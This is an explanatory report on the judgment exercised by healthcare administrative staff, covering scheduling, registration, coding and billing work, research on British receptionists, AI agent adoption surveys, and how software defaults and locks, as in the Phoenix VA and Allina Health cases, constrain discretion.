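# AI agents and the judgment of healthcare administrative staff

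## The staff, their work and their tools

Healthcare administrative staff are the non-clinical workers who schedule and register patients, code and bill for their care, and seek approval from insurers. In the United States, their decisions affect whether and when a patient gets the care a doctor has ordered, and who pays for it. Hospitals and clinics now hand parts of this work to AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to carry out a task over several steps, working with other software or talking to people.

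Much of the work of healthcare administrative staff is routine. The rest calls for judgment, which means the worker has some room to choose and fits the choice to what she knows about one patient. The Bureau of Labor Statistics job profile *Secretaries and Administrative Assistants* sums up the occupation as "routine clerical and organizational tasks", but it also lists decision-making among the qualities these workers need, since they often set priorities and make decisions on an employer's behalf.

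### One knee MRI, from phone call to bill

For example, a woman in her fifties has a right knee that has swollen and locked since a fall. Her doctor suspects a torn meniscus, a pad of cartilage inside the joint, and orders an MRI. She has health insurance through her employer. Billing staff call the insurer her payer, a word that also covers public programs that pay for care. Up to five workers will handle her case, though in a small clinic one person may do several of the jobs. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2023* lists both scheduling appointments and billing patients as possible duties of a medical secretary.

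The scheduler takes her call. He finds the doctor's order in the electronic health record (EHR), the software that holds patient charts and in most hospitals also runs scheduling and billing. He picks a site, a scanner and a time, and asks about pacemakers and metal implants, which can rule out a scan or require a different machine. He also has to guess how long the payer will take to approve the scan. If he books too early, the imaging center may cancel at the last minute and she loses a day's pay, but booking too late means she spends extra weeks on a knee that gives way. The order is marked "routine". When she mentions that she can no longer manage the stairs at work, he can keep the date, offer her a cancelled slot, or call the doctor's office and ask whether the order should be urgent.

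A registrar then confirms who she is and who pays. The EHR may already have a record with her name and a different address, and the registrar has to decide whether it is hers. A wrong guess splits her history across two charts or mixes it with a stranger's. The registrar should also ask where she fell. If she fell at work, the bill probably belongs with her employer's workers' compensation insurer, and her health plan may refuse to pay it. She might learn of the mistake months later, when she gets a bill for the full price of the scan.

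Many payers require approval before an MRI, called prior authorization, and a coordinator at the clinic or hospital requests it. She looks up the payer's criteria, which for a knee often include several weeks of physical therapy or medication without improvement, and picks the chart notes that show the patient meets them. If the therapy dates are missing, she can send the request as it is or hold it for a day and ask the doctor to add them. The payer may refuse a request without the supporting notes, and the patient then waits while the staff start again. An approval for the wrong knee or the wrong site is worse in one way, because the error may go unnoticed until after the scan.

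After a radiologist reads the images and writes a report, a medical coder translates the report into standard codes, one set for what the center did and another for why. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Medical Records Specialists*, coders also act as the link between healthcare providers and billing offices, and records staff meet with nurses and others to clarify diagnoses. Suppose the radiologist writes "probable meniscal tear". Under US outpatient coding rules, a coder cannot record a probable diagnosis as a certain one, so she codes the symptom, knee pain, or asks the radiologist whether he can be more definite. A code that does not match the approved request can lead the payer to refuse payment. A wrong diagnosis can also stay in the patient's record long after the bill is settled.

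People outside the field often confuse the coder with the biller. CCI Training Center, a vocational school, describes the biller as the person who handles communication and money between the provider, the insurers and the patient. The biller sends the payer a claim, an itemized request for payment. The payer's refusal of a claim is a denial, and a formal request to reverse it is an appeal. Staff also call a refused prior authorization a denial. Denials go into a work queue, the ordered list of cases that the system assigns to a worker.

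For each denied claim, the biller decides whether to correct and resubmit it, appeal, write the money off, or bill the patient. Payers set deadlines, so a claim placed too low in the queue can become impossible to win. The patient may properly owe some of the bill, since many US plans have a deductible, an amount she must pay herself before the insurance starts paying. But a biller who passes the charge on to her without checking the denial may be asking for money that the payer owes, and if she cannot pay, the debt may go to a collection agency.

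The receptionist in a British general practice does a different job despite the similar title. The National Health Service charges patients nothing to see a doctor or have a scan, so she does not file claims, appeal denials or seek approval from insurers. Her main decisions are about access to care. She asks why patients are calling, judges how soon they should be seen, and either books them with a doctor, nurse or physiotherapist or sends them to a pharmacist. Her mistakes do not leave patients with a bill, but they waste patients' time and sometimes lead to a missed illness.

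### How many people do this work

The Bureau of Labor Statistics does not count these workers by the job titles hospitals use. Its three closest categories include *Financial Clerks*, which covers billers.

| Bureau category | Roles it covers here | Jobs | Median pay | Projected change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical secretaries and administrative assistants | Scheduling, some insurance and billing work | 850,000 (2024) | $44,640 (2024) | +4% by 2034 |
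| Medical records specialists | Coding and records | 200,700 (2025) | $51,140 (2025) | +8% by 2035 |
| Billing and posting clerks | Billing, in every industry | 429,800 (2024) | $47,170 (2024) | About 0% by 2034 |

Adding the rows would overstate the healthcare workforce, because the billing clerks include people who invoice for warehouses and law firms. It would also leave people out, because neither registrars nor prior-authorization coordinators have their own row. The "medical registrars" in another Bureau category mostly keep disease registries, such as lists of cancer cases.

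The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026), an employer survey that excludes the self-employed, counts 194,720 medical records specialists in May 2025, slightly fewer than the table's coding and records row. For medical secretaries, Office Blues' *Medical Secretaries and Administrative Assistants*, an unofficial copy of the same survey's data, gives a count of 961,610 in May 2025, which is newer than the table's. That is well above the 850,000 in the Bureau's own profile, so the official number is safer to quote.

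The Bureau expects an aging population to need more coders, though it adds that AI coding tools may affect demand. It expects automated invoicing to slow the growth in billing jobs.

### Four kinds of tool

Software has shaped this work for decades, and people now call much of that software "AI". To understand how these tools affect a worker's judgment, it is useful to distinguish them by the work they leave for her to do.

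A fixed rule does the same thing in every case that meets its condition. For example, a registration screen may not close until the registrar enters the insurance number, or a billing system may hold any knee claim that lacks a code for left or right. Someone wrote the rule in advance, and the worker can usually see what triggered it, even if she can't get around it.

A model trained on past cases might produce a risk score estimating that the MRI patient has a 30 percent chance of missing her appointment, or that her claim has a high chance of denial. The score has no effect until a person or another program acts on it, so most of the consequences depend on what the clinic does with it, such as making a reminder call or booking a second patient into the same slot.

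A suggestion tool drafts work that a person then accepts, edits or rejects. Coding programs, for example, propose codes from the radiologist's report. Epic, which makes a widely used EHR, launched a tool in 2024 that drafts appeal letters for denied claims. Epic says about 1,000 hospitals use it, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *27% of health systems pay for commercial AI licenses*. The same article says that Mount Sinai, a New York health system, reported 3 percent more overturned denials after it adopted similar tools, worth an estimated $12 million a year. These figures do not show how much the staff changed the drafts before sending them.

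PYMNTS's *Healthcare AI Agents Help Patients Get Care Faster* describes AI agents as systems that carry out the steps of a task themselves: they collect information, move between programs, start actions and keep working toward a set goal. In the knee case, an agent might read the chart, find the payer's criteria, fill in the request on the payer's website and check each morning for an answer. The coordinator would see the case if the agent passed it to her or something went wrong.

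Real products can fit more than one of these categories. An agent may follow fixed rules and also consult a risk score. A coding tool that submits its own suggestion when nobody objects within a day is closer to an agent than to a drafting aid, whatever its vendor calls it. This affects the adoption figures, because surveys rarely define the terms this precisely.

### How far agents are in use

Estimates of how many health organizations use agents run from almost none to more than half. KLAS Research, a firm that studies healthcare software, found one organization using agentic AI among those it interviewed for its 2025 update, according to HIT Consultant's *KLAS Releases 2025 Healthcare AI Update* (December 2025). Microsoft and the Health Management Academy surveyed senior executives at US provider organizations and found similarly little live use, with 43 percent piloting or testing agents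 and 3 percent using them in live workflows, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *43% of healthcare leaders piloting agentic AI*. Microsoft sells such software, so it had little reason to understate live use.

The consultancy McKinsey reports that 19 percent of its respondents had implemented agents and another 51 percent were at the proof-of-concept stage. The respondents include insurers and healthcare technology firms as well as providers, and the technology firms lead in implementation, which probably raises the average. Only 1 percent of McKinsey's respondents had no plans for agents, while a third of those in the Microsoft survey had no plans to explore them within the next year or two, so the two surveys are very unlikely to have sampled the same population.

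The highest and most recent figure comes from Black Book Research's *Healthcare Leaders Identify Priorities for Agentic AI Adoption in 2027-2028* (2026), published in November. It reports that 52.7 percent of 182 healthcare operators, a group that includes health plans as well as hospitals and medical groups, had at least one live agentic workflow. Black Book chose its panel by hand and warns that the findings are not national adoption rates. The difference between this figure and Microsoft's 3 percent therefore doesn't measure a year's growth, although some growth is likely. A smaller share of the same panel, 36.8 percent, rated their organizations very or fully ready to govern agents that act within set policies while people manage the exceptions.

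Surveys that ask about particular tools give a steadier picture. Eliciting Insights, a market research firm, polled executives at 120 US health systems for 2026. Fierce Healthcare's *Health system AI adoption surges in 2026 with execs reporting increased ROI* gives these results:

- 36 percent used AI coding tools
- 25 percent used denial prediction, which is a risk score
- 25 percent used administrative chatbots
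- 21 percent used AI to pre-fill technical appeals, which typically turn on paperwork, and 19 percent used it for clinical appeals, which argue that the patient needed the care

A separate survey in Medical Economics (2026) found that 41 percent of organizations use AI for scheduling and access. Crosson, Greenwald and colleagues report in *AI in revenue cycle is delivering results across healthcare* that roughly 20 to 40 percent of provider organizations make broad or enterprise-wide use of AI tools for billing, depending on the task. They work for Oliver Wyman, a consultancy, and write as advocates of the technology. Still, the ranges agree fairly well. In 2026, roughly a fifth to two-fifths of the organizations surveyed used AI for a given administrative task, and much of that AI scored cases or drafted text for a person to finish.

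Vendors forecast much more automation. Pennic (2026), in *Innovaccer-CHIME 2030 Survey Reveals AI Will Automate Nearly Two-Thirds of Administrative Work*, reports a prediction that leading health systems will automate about 62 percent of administrative tasks by 2030 and do three times the work with the same staff. Innovaccer sells healthcare AI, and the figure is based on what 73 health-system leaders expect.

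Intermountain Health, which runs 33 hospitals from Salt Lake City, told Becker's Hospital Review that its agents' biggest effect so far was in IT and operational support. One agent had sorted more than 150,000 IT incident tickets in five months and saved an estimated 20,000 staff hours. Agents in the call center cancel, reschedule and confirm appointments, a much more limited task than deciding how soon a woman with a locked knee needs her scan. Another tool compares clinical notes with each payer's requirements, and Intermountain credits it with a 50 percent improvement in the outcomes of denied claims. All of these figures come from executives, without an outside check.

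Northwestern Medicine, an 11-hospital system in Chicago, reported early success with agents in administrative workflows, documentation support and coding. Eric Shelley, a vice president there, called these "lower-stakes" settings that can accommodate "a reasonable error tolerance", and said the tolerance in clinical work is essentially zero. The comparison is fair for surgery or drug dosing, but the error rate a hospital can tolerate is an average over thousands of claims, which doesn't help a patient whose MRI was given the wrong code.

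## What discretion is and when it helps a patient

Discretion is a worker's freedom to choose among actions that the rules and the software both allow. The scheduler in the knee case has some discretion, since nobody will reprimand him whether he keeps the patient's date or tries to get her an earlier one.

A worker can use discretion without judgment, for instance by giving a cancelled slot to a cousin instead of the patient who needs it most. But he needs discretion to exercise much judgment. If he can't move a "routine" order in the software, he may see exactly what the patient needs but only be able to phone someone who can move it.

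Tacit knowledge is what a worker has learned from experience and would struggle to write down. The scheduler may have a sense of which imaging center tends to have late cancellations, or which callers play down their symptoms. Good judgment often draws on this knowledge, but prejudice in it can go unnoticed because it isn't written down for colleagues to check.

A workaround gets a result that the rules or the software would otherwise block. For example, a scheduler might mark an order "urgent" himself to open up an earlier slot. This may help the patient he is booking, but it may also delay another patient whose doctor did mark the order urgent. In practice, the line between discretion and a workaround depends partly on what supervisors tolerate.

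### Lipsky's street-level bureaucrats

Much of the research on discretion in front-line work starts from Lipsky's *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980), a book about teachers, police officers, welfare workers and others in American public services who deal with the public directly and decide, within limits, what each person gets. Lipsky argued that their decisions, routines and ways of coping with pressure effectively become the policy. For example, a legislature may promise help to everyone who qualifies, but if busy clerks ask some applicants for extra papers and approve others without them, the policy that applicants experience is this unequal treatment.

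Lipsky counted clerks among these workers, including closely supervised clerks in welfare and public housing offices. He also doubted that more rules would mean less discretion. Most welfare departments had so many regulations, and changed them so often, that staff could only enforce them selectively. A prior-authorization coordinator who deals with a dozen payers, each with its own criteria, is in a similar position.

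He gave several reasons why discretion survives attempts to remove it. Some situations are too complicated for anyone to write full instructions in advance. Others call for a response to the person, because the public wants compassion for special circumstances as well as impartiality. He added that discretion supports workers' self-regard and encourages clients to believe that their well-being depends on the worker. That last reason helps explain why discretion persists but is a weak argument for keeping it.

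Lipsky had reservations about how these workers used their freedom. They had too many cases and too little time, so they dealt with people in bulk. At best they found "benign modes of mass processing", and at worst they fell into favoritism and stereotyping. As a result, he saw reformers alternate between restricting discretion and giving it to better-trained staff. Some health planners wrote scripts for untrained ambulance dispatchers, while others wanted to replace untrained admission clerks with health professionals who would be more sensitive to patients' problems. He also wrote in 1980 that society was not prepared to leave decisions about people to "machines and programmed formats". That is less certain now that software agents cancel and reschedule appointments.

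The theory fits some administrative staff better than others. A receptionist in the National Health Service works in a public service, talks to patients and has too few appointments to give out. An American scheduler or registrar often works for a private employer but does much the same work. A coder seldom meets patients, so the pressures of dealing with people face to face hardly apply to her, but she still has to decide how to handle a diagnosis recorded as "probable meniscal tear". Lipsky treated discretion as a matter of degree, and noted that a patrolman handling gun permit applications has little of it.

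### What researchers saw at British reception desks

The closest study of clerical judgment is *Receptionist input to quality and safety in repeat prescribing* (2011), by Swinglehurst, Greenhalgh and colleagues. They spent 395 hours in four urban general practices and shadowed 56 reception and administrative staff, as well as doctors and nurses. A repeat prescription is one that a patient gets without seeing the doctor each time. The patient asks for the drug, a receptionist finds it on the computer's list of approved repeats and prints the prescription, and a doctor signs it.

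More than half of the requests they observed did not match the list, because the drug was missing, had a different name or dose, or was requested before or after its due date. The researchers call all of these requests exceptions. This report uses the word more narrowly, for cases in which the usual rule gives the wrong result. A request that comes three days early may be harmless. Staff had to stop and think about more than half of the requests, but the list would probably have failed a much smaller share of patients.

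In Dale, a patient asked for tamoxifen, a breast cancer drug, and stapled the empty box to her request. The drug was not on her repeat list or among her past drugs. The receptionist saw from the box that a hospital pharmacy had supplied it, printed the prescription and put it on the pile for the doctor to sign, adding "I know they will". In Clover, a patient phoned from a unit for homeless families to ask for co-codamol, an opioid painkiller, and the screen showed a warning of possible overuse. The clerk remembered that the doctor had recently raised the patient's allowance from 100 tablets to 200, but started typing him a question anyway. A colleague overheard and said that the patient had made an urgent request to the out-of-hours service that weekend. The clerk found nothing about it on the computer, concluded that nobody had scanned the letter about it yet, and left herself a note to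 come back to the co-codamol request later that day.

The practices gave their staff very different amounts of discretion. Receptionists in Beech could print a prescription for a drug the patient had taken before and attach a form, the "repeat alert", on which they explained what was unusual about it. They often suggested an answer, the doctor decided, and his reply helped them with the next such case. Clerks in Clover sent the doctor a message about every request that did not match, roughly half of the total, and printed nothing until he replied. Elm had no agreed way to ask the doctor. Its receptionists stuck notes reading "OK to give?" on prescriptions without mentioning the checks they had already done, so the doctors remained largely unaware of this work.

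Swinglehurst and colleagues did not measure harm to patients, so their study cannot establish whether Beech was safer than Clover. It does show that staff with the same software and the same kind of requests can exercise judgment very differently, depending on how easily they can ask a doctor.

Litchfield, Gale and colleagues (2023), in *You're only a receptionist, what do you want to know for?*, applied Lipsky's theory to receptionists. They reanalyzed 2019 interviews with 19 receptionists at five practices in the English West Midlands. One practice asked patients to call before five o'clock. A woman phoned at ten to six and said her leg was blue and had swollen to twice its size, which can be a sign of a blood clot. The receptionist could have told her to call back in the morning, but she found the doctor and asked to add the woman to his list. He saw her within 20 minutes. Technically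 this bent the rule, but the doctor agreed to it, and the researchers found that senior staff tacitly accepted such exceptions.

The receptionists said they used "common sense", which Litchfield and colleagues describe as tacit knowledge that comes from life experience and is therefore open to wrong assumptions and bias. The study's interview evidence has a related weakness, because people are more likely to remember a patient with a blue leg whom they correctly treated as urgent than one they wrongly sent home.

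The wider literature also gives little evidence of how often receptionists use their discretion well. *Impact of the clinically oriented roles of a general practice receptionist* (Ban, Greenfield and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 29 British studies, 20 of them qualitative and only one a controlled trial. Whenever appointments ran short, receptionists ended up triaging patients, or sorting them by urgency, typically without structured support. They felt confident about their clerical work and anxious about tasks such as giving out abnormal test results. Many patients distrusted them, and some believed they hid appointments to protect the doctors. The review is good evidence that receptionists have discretion and often find it uncomfortable.

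That distrust has a long history. In 1985 the sociologists Arber and Sawyer, drawing on a survey of 1,000 adults, described the receptionist as a "dragon behind the desk" and attributed the public's hostility to her power over access. For *Bugbears in the Waiting Room*, Pope, Driessen and colleagues (2025) observed eight English practices between 2022 and 2024 and interviewed 70 staff and 74 patients. Receptionists still protected some slots for children, the very old, the dying and people with mental health conditions. But many of the refusals now resulted from the computer system, which released appointments at set times. On a busy morning these could run out in 10 to 15 minutes.

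Receptionists made use of this by tapping at the keyboard, sighing, and telling patients there was "nothing left on the system", which made them seem to be on the patient's side. Pope and colleagues call this bureaucratic distancing. Staff also redirected patients to a pharmacist, a physiotherapist or an online form, and the pharmacist sometimes sent the patient back the same day. Often there really were no appointments left, but a patient cannot tell whether that is true or the receptionist is holding back the last slot. Software can therefore make discretion harder to see without removing it.

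### The case for taking discretion away

A receptionist may give different answers to two patients with the same facts, whereas a fixed rule would give them the same one. Litchfield and colleagues cite research from other public services in which front-line workers were more lenient toward people who shared their social characteristics. *Protocol for using mixed methods and process improvement methodologies* (Litchfield, Gale and colleagues, 2016) summarizes earlier work on receptionists and reports that some made moral judgments about patients from their appearance, accent and ethnicity, and that these could influence who got access. Receptionists also seem to differ demographically from many of the communities they serve. In *Understanding the invisible workforce*, Litchfield, Burrows and colleagues (2022) surveyed 70 receptionists, of whom 97 percent were white and 99 percent were women.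 They had wanted 383 responses and warn that the sample may not be representative. Still, if receptionists do small favors mostly for people like themselves, those favors could add up to a gap in access that no receptionist intended.

Unequal leniency is a plausible risk at reception desks, but nobody has shown that it happens there, and its size is unknown. Ban and colleagues say that researchers have yet to study it in general practice receptionists. Pope and colleagues saw no systematic pattern by ethnicity or age in who got an appointment, although a small bias would be hard to see by watching eight practices.

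Inconsistency is easier to document. When a patient wanted a drug she had taken before, staff in Beech printed the prescription straight away, while staff in Clover had to wait for a doctor's reply. Dale had a rule against taking requests by phone, but its staff took them from care homes, from women who wanted contraceptive pills and had booked a blood pressure check, and from elderly patients who needed elastic stockings. These exceptions were kind, but patients who believed the rule and didn't ask missed out on them. Some judgments were also worrying. When the computer in Elm warned that a patient was taking too little olanzapine, an antipsychotic, a receptionist said they did nothing about under-use and typed "aware" to clear the message.

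Many staff have little preparation for these decisions. Only 26 percent of the receptionists in the 2022 survey had any training in basic triage, and a supervisor told Pope and colleagues that she did not like making decisions that called for clinical knowledge. Some workers might therefore welcome a firm rule. According to the 2016 summary, such a rule can give receptionists legitimacy and support when they have to negotiate with a patient.

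The most serious case comes from the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs hospitals for former members of the US military. According to AHRQ PSNet (2014), a federal patient-safety site, the VA's inspector general found that many veterans in Phoenix waited months for a primary care appointment, partly because the scheduling process had been manipulated to let the hospital appear to meet the VA's quality metrics. IAVA (2014), a veterans' organization, reports that 1,700 waiting veterans were missing from the electronic waiting list for appointments. HMP Global Learning Network reports that investigators found multiple lists that hid the true waits, and that VA secretary Eric Shinseki resigned two days after the interim report. The inspector general's final report, *Review of Alleged Patient Deaths, Patient Wait Times, and Scheduling Practices*, concluded that barriers to access had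 harmed the quality of care, and made 24 recommendations. The VA (2014) said it had contacted more than 5,000 veterans in Phoenix to speed up their care, including everyone it had identified on unofficial lists.

A program that recorded the date of every request and kept a single list would have made those waits much harder to hide, and pressure from managers would not have changed what it recorded. Anyone who defends discretion has to accept that a rigid program would probably have served the veterans in Phoenix better than the staff did.

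### Replies

The secret lists in Phoenix were not discretion in the sense used here, because they broke VA policy. The motive for them also came from above, from metrics that made a hospital with long waits look bad. That motive would have remained even if schedulers had not been free to decide which veteran most needed the next slot. However, people at the hospital were able to falsify waiting times because they controlled the records. It therefore seems sensible to give schedulers a say in who goes first without letting them alter the dates that show how long everyone else has waited.

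Fixed rules can also be unfair to patients. Handing out appointments in the order people call favors patients who are free at eight in the morning and know the system. Pope and colleagues met regular patients who set several alarms so they could phone exactly on time, and a woman in her seventies who complained of being 17th in the queue and paying for the call. At one practice in the 2023 study, staff released five or six "emergency" appointments at half past two each day to whoever asked first, although they could sometimes have used twenty. Rules like this take no account of need, but a manager can see what is wrong with them and fix them for everyone at once, which is much harder to do with the habits of a dozen receptionists.

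Taking a decision away from a clerk often just moves it to someone else. In Clover it went to the doctors, who had to answer messages about half of the requests. With online triage, much depends on how well patients describe their symptoms.

A practice can reduce inconsistency without banning discretion. Beech's form listed the common problems and included an instruction to refer anything the receptionist was unsure about. A doctor made the final decision. Swinglehurst and colleagues think the form made receptionists more consistent with one another. It also put their reasoning in writing, so a doctor could correct it.

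### When discretion beats a fixed rule

Staff with discretion will put right some of the rule's mistakes and spoil some decisions that the rule had right. Whether patients gain overall depends on the balance. Suppose a clinic gives every MRI order marked "routine" the next open date, and is thinking of letting its schedulers depart from that rule. Five quantities matter:

- e is the share of cases that are exceptions, where the rule gives the wrong result
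- h is the share of exceptions that the schedulers rightly change
- f is the share of ordinary cases that they wrongly change
- G is the gain from each right change
- L is the loss from each wrong one

Averaged over all patients, the right changes are worth e·h·G and the wrong changes cost (1 − e)·f·L. Discretion beats the fixed rule when

**e·h·G > (1 − e)·f·L**

In an invented example, a clinic has 1,000 patients, and 5 percent of them are exceptions to its rule. The schedulers catch 60 percent of the exceptions. A right change gains a patient 10 points, and a wrong one loses a patient 3 points. The schedulers put 30 of the 50 exceptions right, for a gain of 300 points, or 0.30 per patient. If they also wrongly change 2 percent of the 950 ordinary cases, 19 patients lose 3 points each. That averages about 0.06 points across all 1,000 patients, so discretion does much more good than harm.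 If they wrongly change 15 percent, the average loss is about 0.43 points, and the clinic should keep its rule. The gain and the loss are equal when they wrongly change about 10.5 percent of ordinary cases.

The schedulers spot exceptions equally well in both versions, and the result depends on whether they leave ordinary cases alone. A kind scheduler who moves up everyone who sounds upset may do more harm than good. He is unlikely to find out, because the patients who lose out are further down the list and never learn that someone else got their slot.

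The case for discretion also weakens as the rule improves. If the clinic rewrites its rule to cover the common exceptions, so that only 1 percent of cases still go wrong, discretion helps on balance only if the schedulers mistakenly change no more than about 2 percent of ordinary cases.

Discretion is more likely to help when staff ask the doctor instead of deciding themselves. When a receptionist in Beech flagged a prescription that turned out to be fine, the main loss was a little of the doctor's time. If a wrong flag loses half a point instead of 3, discretion helps on balance even when staff wrongly flag 15 percent of ordinary cases (0.30 against 0.07). This assumes that the doctor reads the flag, but some receptionists in Swinglehurst's study worried that doctors signed prescriptions without checking them thoroughly.

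An average can hide unfairness between groups of patients. Suppose two groups are the same size and have the same number of exceptions, but schedulers catch 80 percent of the exceptions among patients who resemble them and 40 percent among the others. The average is still 60 percent, so the inequality gives the same result, although the second group gets half as much help. A clinic would have to do the calculation separately for each group. It would first have to collect the data, since neither the two ethnographies nor the 2023 interviews measured how often staff were right to depart from a rule.

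### Does automating routine work free staff for judgment?

People who sell or buy AI agents often say that the agents will take over the routine cases and leave staff more time for the difficult ones. Ryan Smith, an Intermountain executive, told Becker's Hospital Review that the system's AI tools were "enabling staff to support more complex, higher-value interactions". For this to help patients who need an exception, four things have to be true:

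1. Software can tell exceptions from routine cases early.
2. Agents stop when they reach an exception.
3. Staff have the time, the information and the permission to decide otherwise.
4. Enough skilled staff remain.

Software can spot a request that does not match a list, but many exceptions look routine until someone says something unexpected. The knee patient's order is marked "routine", and the stairs come up in passing. The co-codamol request set off a warning, but the most useful fact about it was in a colleague's memory and an unscanned letter. Some requests also seem more urgent than they are. One receptionist in the 2023 study said that callers with chest pain sometimes turn out to have a chest infection, so she asks about other symptoms before she tells anyone to call an ambulance.

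An agent that notices something odd still has to stop, and a later section covers tests of whether agents do. But an agent that followed Clover's practice would pass about half of all repeat requests to a person, saving far less time than a vendor is likely to promise. An agent that stopped less often would save more time but let more exceptions through.

When a case reaches a human receptionist, she needs something to offer the patient. Automation can shorten the phone queue, but it does not create appointments, and a receptionist with six emergency slots for twenty patients will still turn most of them away. She also needs a doctor she can ask, which staff had in Beech but not in Elm. Automation may not give her more time, either. Intermountain says its human resources agent does the work of about 40 full-time positions, but that frees people for harder cases only if the employer keeps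 them and gives them such cases to handle.

The supply of skilled staff may be the hardest to protect. The receptionists whom Swinglehurst and colleagues followed had learned most of what they knew on the job. Several said that their training covered the official protocol and the software, but not the judgments they had to make in real time. They kept notebooks, listened to one another's calls and learned from the doctors' answers. A receptionist who has handled hundreds of ordinary requests has a better chance of noticing an unusual one, but an agent would take over the ordinary requests. Reception staff in British general practice are already leaving at the highest rate on record, according to Ban and colleagues. If a practice automates the ordinary requests and does not replace the people who leave, the next unusual request may go to someone who has handled very few requests of any kind.

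## Defaults, required fields and locks at registration

A default is what a system does if the worker does nothing, and a registrar who is free to change it may rarely do so. When the knee patient arrives for her MRI, the registrar is free to ask where she fell, whether she has changed jobs or which language she prefers. But the screen already shows answers from an earlier visit, other patients are waiting, and he can finish by clicking "confirm". The default here is to bill her employer's health plan, and that will happen unless something prompts him to stop.

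### From a preselected option to a lock

Software and office procedures can push a worker toward one outcome in at least six ways. The table lists them roughly in order of strength.

| Device | Can the worker do otherwise? | What does it cost? | Would anyone learn of a wrong result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preselected option | Yes, with a click | The time to ask the patient | Unlikely, because an untouched field looks like an answer |
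| Script | Yes, by changing the words | Possibly a reprimand | A supervisor who listens in might, but the patient doesn't know what the worker left out |
| Queue order | Usually, by opening a case further down | Other cases wait longer | Often only after a deadline has passed |
| Required field | Only by entering something else | A search for the answer, or a false entry | Unlikely if the entry looks plausible |
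| Automatic submission after a delay | Yes, until the time runs out | Checking this case before others fall due | Unlikely, because unchecked cases look like approved ones |
| Lock | No, except by asking someone else | A phone call, or turning the patient away | The worker knows at once, but managers may not |

A default restricts a registrar less than a required field or a lock does, but it is one of the hardest of these devices to notice. If the language field starts out as "English", a registrar can change it in a second. If he leaves it alone, the record looks the same as if he had asked and the patient had said English, so a manager who reads the records later cannot tell which patients he asked.

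Queue order affects patients when staff do not have time for every case. If the software sorts cases by expected bill, a registrar may not check the insurance for a cheap follow-up visit before the patient arrives. This can happen even if he is free to open any case and never decided to neglect hers.

The danger of a required field is that staff will make up an answer. If a patient has left her insurance card at home and the screen will not close without a number, the registrar may enter zeros or last year's number. A plausible number gives the biller no reason to call the patient, as a blank would have. *Workarounds in Electronic Health Record Systems* (Blijleven, Hoxha and Jaspers, 2022) reviewed research on such workarounds and concluded that they look helpful at first but frequently put safety, quality and efficiency at risk.

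With automatic submission, the worker can step in but often doesn't have enough time. If 60 claims go out at five o'clock and each takes ten minutes to check, a biller who works eight hours without a break can check 48, and the other 12 go out unchecked.

A lock stops the worker from taking an action, whatever her reason. She at least knows it has stopped her, so she can complain or call someone with more authority.

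The ranking of these controls by force is only approximate. A script can constrain a worker more than a required field does if her supervisor listens to every call and the field accepts "unknown". Designers' names for the controls can also mislead. *Implementation of mandatory opioid prescribing limits in North Carolina*, a study of prescribers and administrators, distinguishes soft stops, which a prescriber can close without making a decision, from hard stops, which require a response before she can continue. One administrator in the study described "alerts" that stopped prescribers from exceeding the limit, which sounds more like a lock.

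### Street-level, screen-level and system-level work

Lipsky described officials who decide cases face to face. Bovens and Zouridis (2002), in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*, traced what happened to such officials as computers took over their decisions in two large Dutch operations, student grants and traffic fines.

In the early years of student grants, officials had wide discretion, and some used it badly. They might give a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. A department head who saw a student arrive by car decided that anyone who could afford a car could pay for his own education. This was a street-level bureaucracy, in which a person handled the whole case and any computer only stored information.

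The agency brought in computers in the mid-1960s, at first to keep records and print decisions. But automating one step meant standardizing the steps before it, and by the early 1980s an officer could do little more than accept or reject what the computer proposed. Bovens and Zouridis call this a screen-level bureaucracy, in which officials still handle cases, but through fixed forms and decision trees and with little discretion. After a new law in 1986, most of the staff just typed in the students' forms.

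In a system-level bureaucracy, applicants enter their own data or the software fetches it from other agencies, and an official looks at a case only if the citizen complains or objects. The remaining staff design and manage the systems, answer questions and deal with objections.

Bovens and Zouridis argue that discretion moves to the system designers, who have to decide what a vague term in the law means before they can program it. A Dutch court rejected how the designers of the student grant system had interpreted the rules on travel expenses. When a designer misreads a rule, the error affects every applicant it covers, not just one official's cases.

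The software ended decisions based on sewing or cars, but it also made some reasonable exceptions impossible. Dutch drivers who could prove that a traffic sign was missing used to have a chance of getting a lower fine from the public prosecutor. They lost that chance under the automated system, partly because of the software and partly because lawmakers had also changed the law. Bovens and Zouridis recommend hardship clauses, which let citizens raise circumstances that the program doesn't consider.

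Most American registrars do screen-level work. They talk to each patient, but the form determines what they can record, which may be an awkward middle position. Bovens and Zouridis cite a study by Groothuis and Svensson in which officials made most errors when an expert system supported them incompletely and they relied on it too heavily. Their decisions were legally sounder when the system supported them fully. But that research concerned agencies that apply detailed laws to thousands of similar cases, and Bovens and Zouridis expressly exclude health workers. Checking whether an insurance plan is active resembles the work of those agencies, while finding out whether a fall happened at work depends more on the conversation.

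### The locked records at Allina Health

Allina Health, a nonprofit system with more than 100 hospitals and clinics in Minnesota and Wisconsin, adopted a policy in 2006 on patients who owed it money. According to The New York Times' *Allina Health System cuts off patients with medical debt* (2023), a 12-page document explained to staff how to cancel the appointments of patients with at least $4,500 in unpaid debt and lock their electronic health records so that nobody could book new ones. Allina said it cut patients off only after they had run up at least $1,500 of unpaid debt three separate times, and only after phone calls and repeated letters about financial help.

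Serena Gragert, a scheduler at an Allina clinic in Minneapolis until 2021, said she could not book appointments for some of these patients in the computer system. She could hear why a patient needed a visit but still could not book one. Clinical staff ran into the same lock. Beth Gunhus, a nurse practitioner, saw three children who shared a bed with their mother. One of the children had scabies, a contagious skin condition caused by mites. Gunhus wanted to treat the whole family but could prescribe for only two of the children, because unpaid bills had locked the third child's account.

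Allina's emergency rooms still treated everyone, but its clinics turned away patients with chronic illnesses. One woman had waited four months to see a specialist when Allina canceled the appointment. She and her husband set up payment plans totaling $580 a month, but Allina did not restore the appointment because it required patients to pay the whole debt first. The policy made exceptions for patients who got a loan through the hospital or filed for bankruptcy.

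Gragert and other employees said some of the excluded patients had incomes low enough for Medicaid, the public insurance program for poor people. Those patients would also have qualified for free care under Allina's assistance policy, which Allina's spokesperson did not dispute. By Allina's own standards, the lock gave the wrong result for them. Staff could enforce the debt policy without the patient doing anything, but to get free care, patients had to know it existed and apply.

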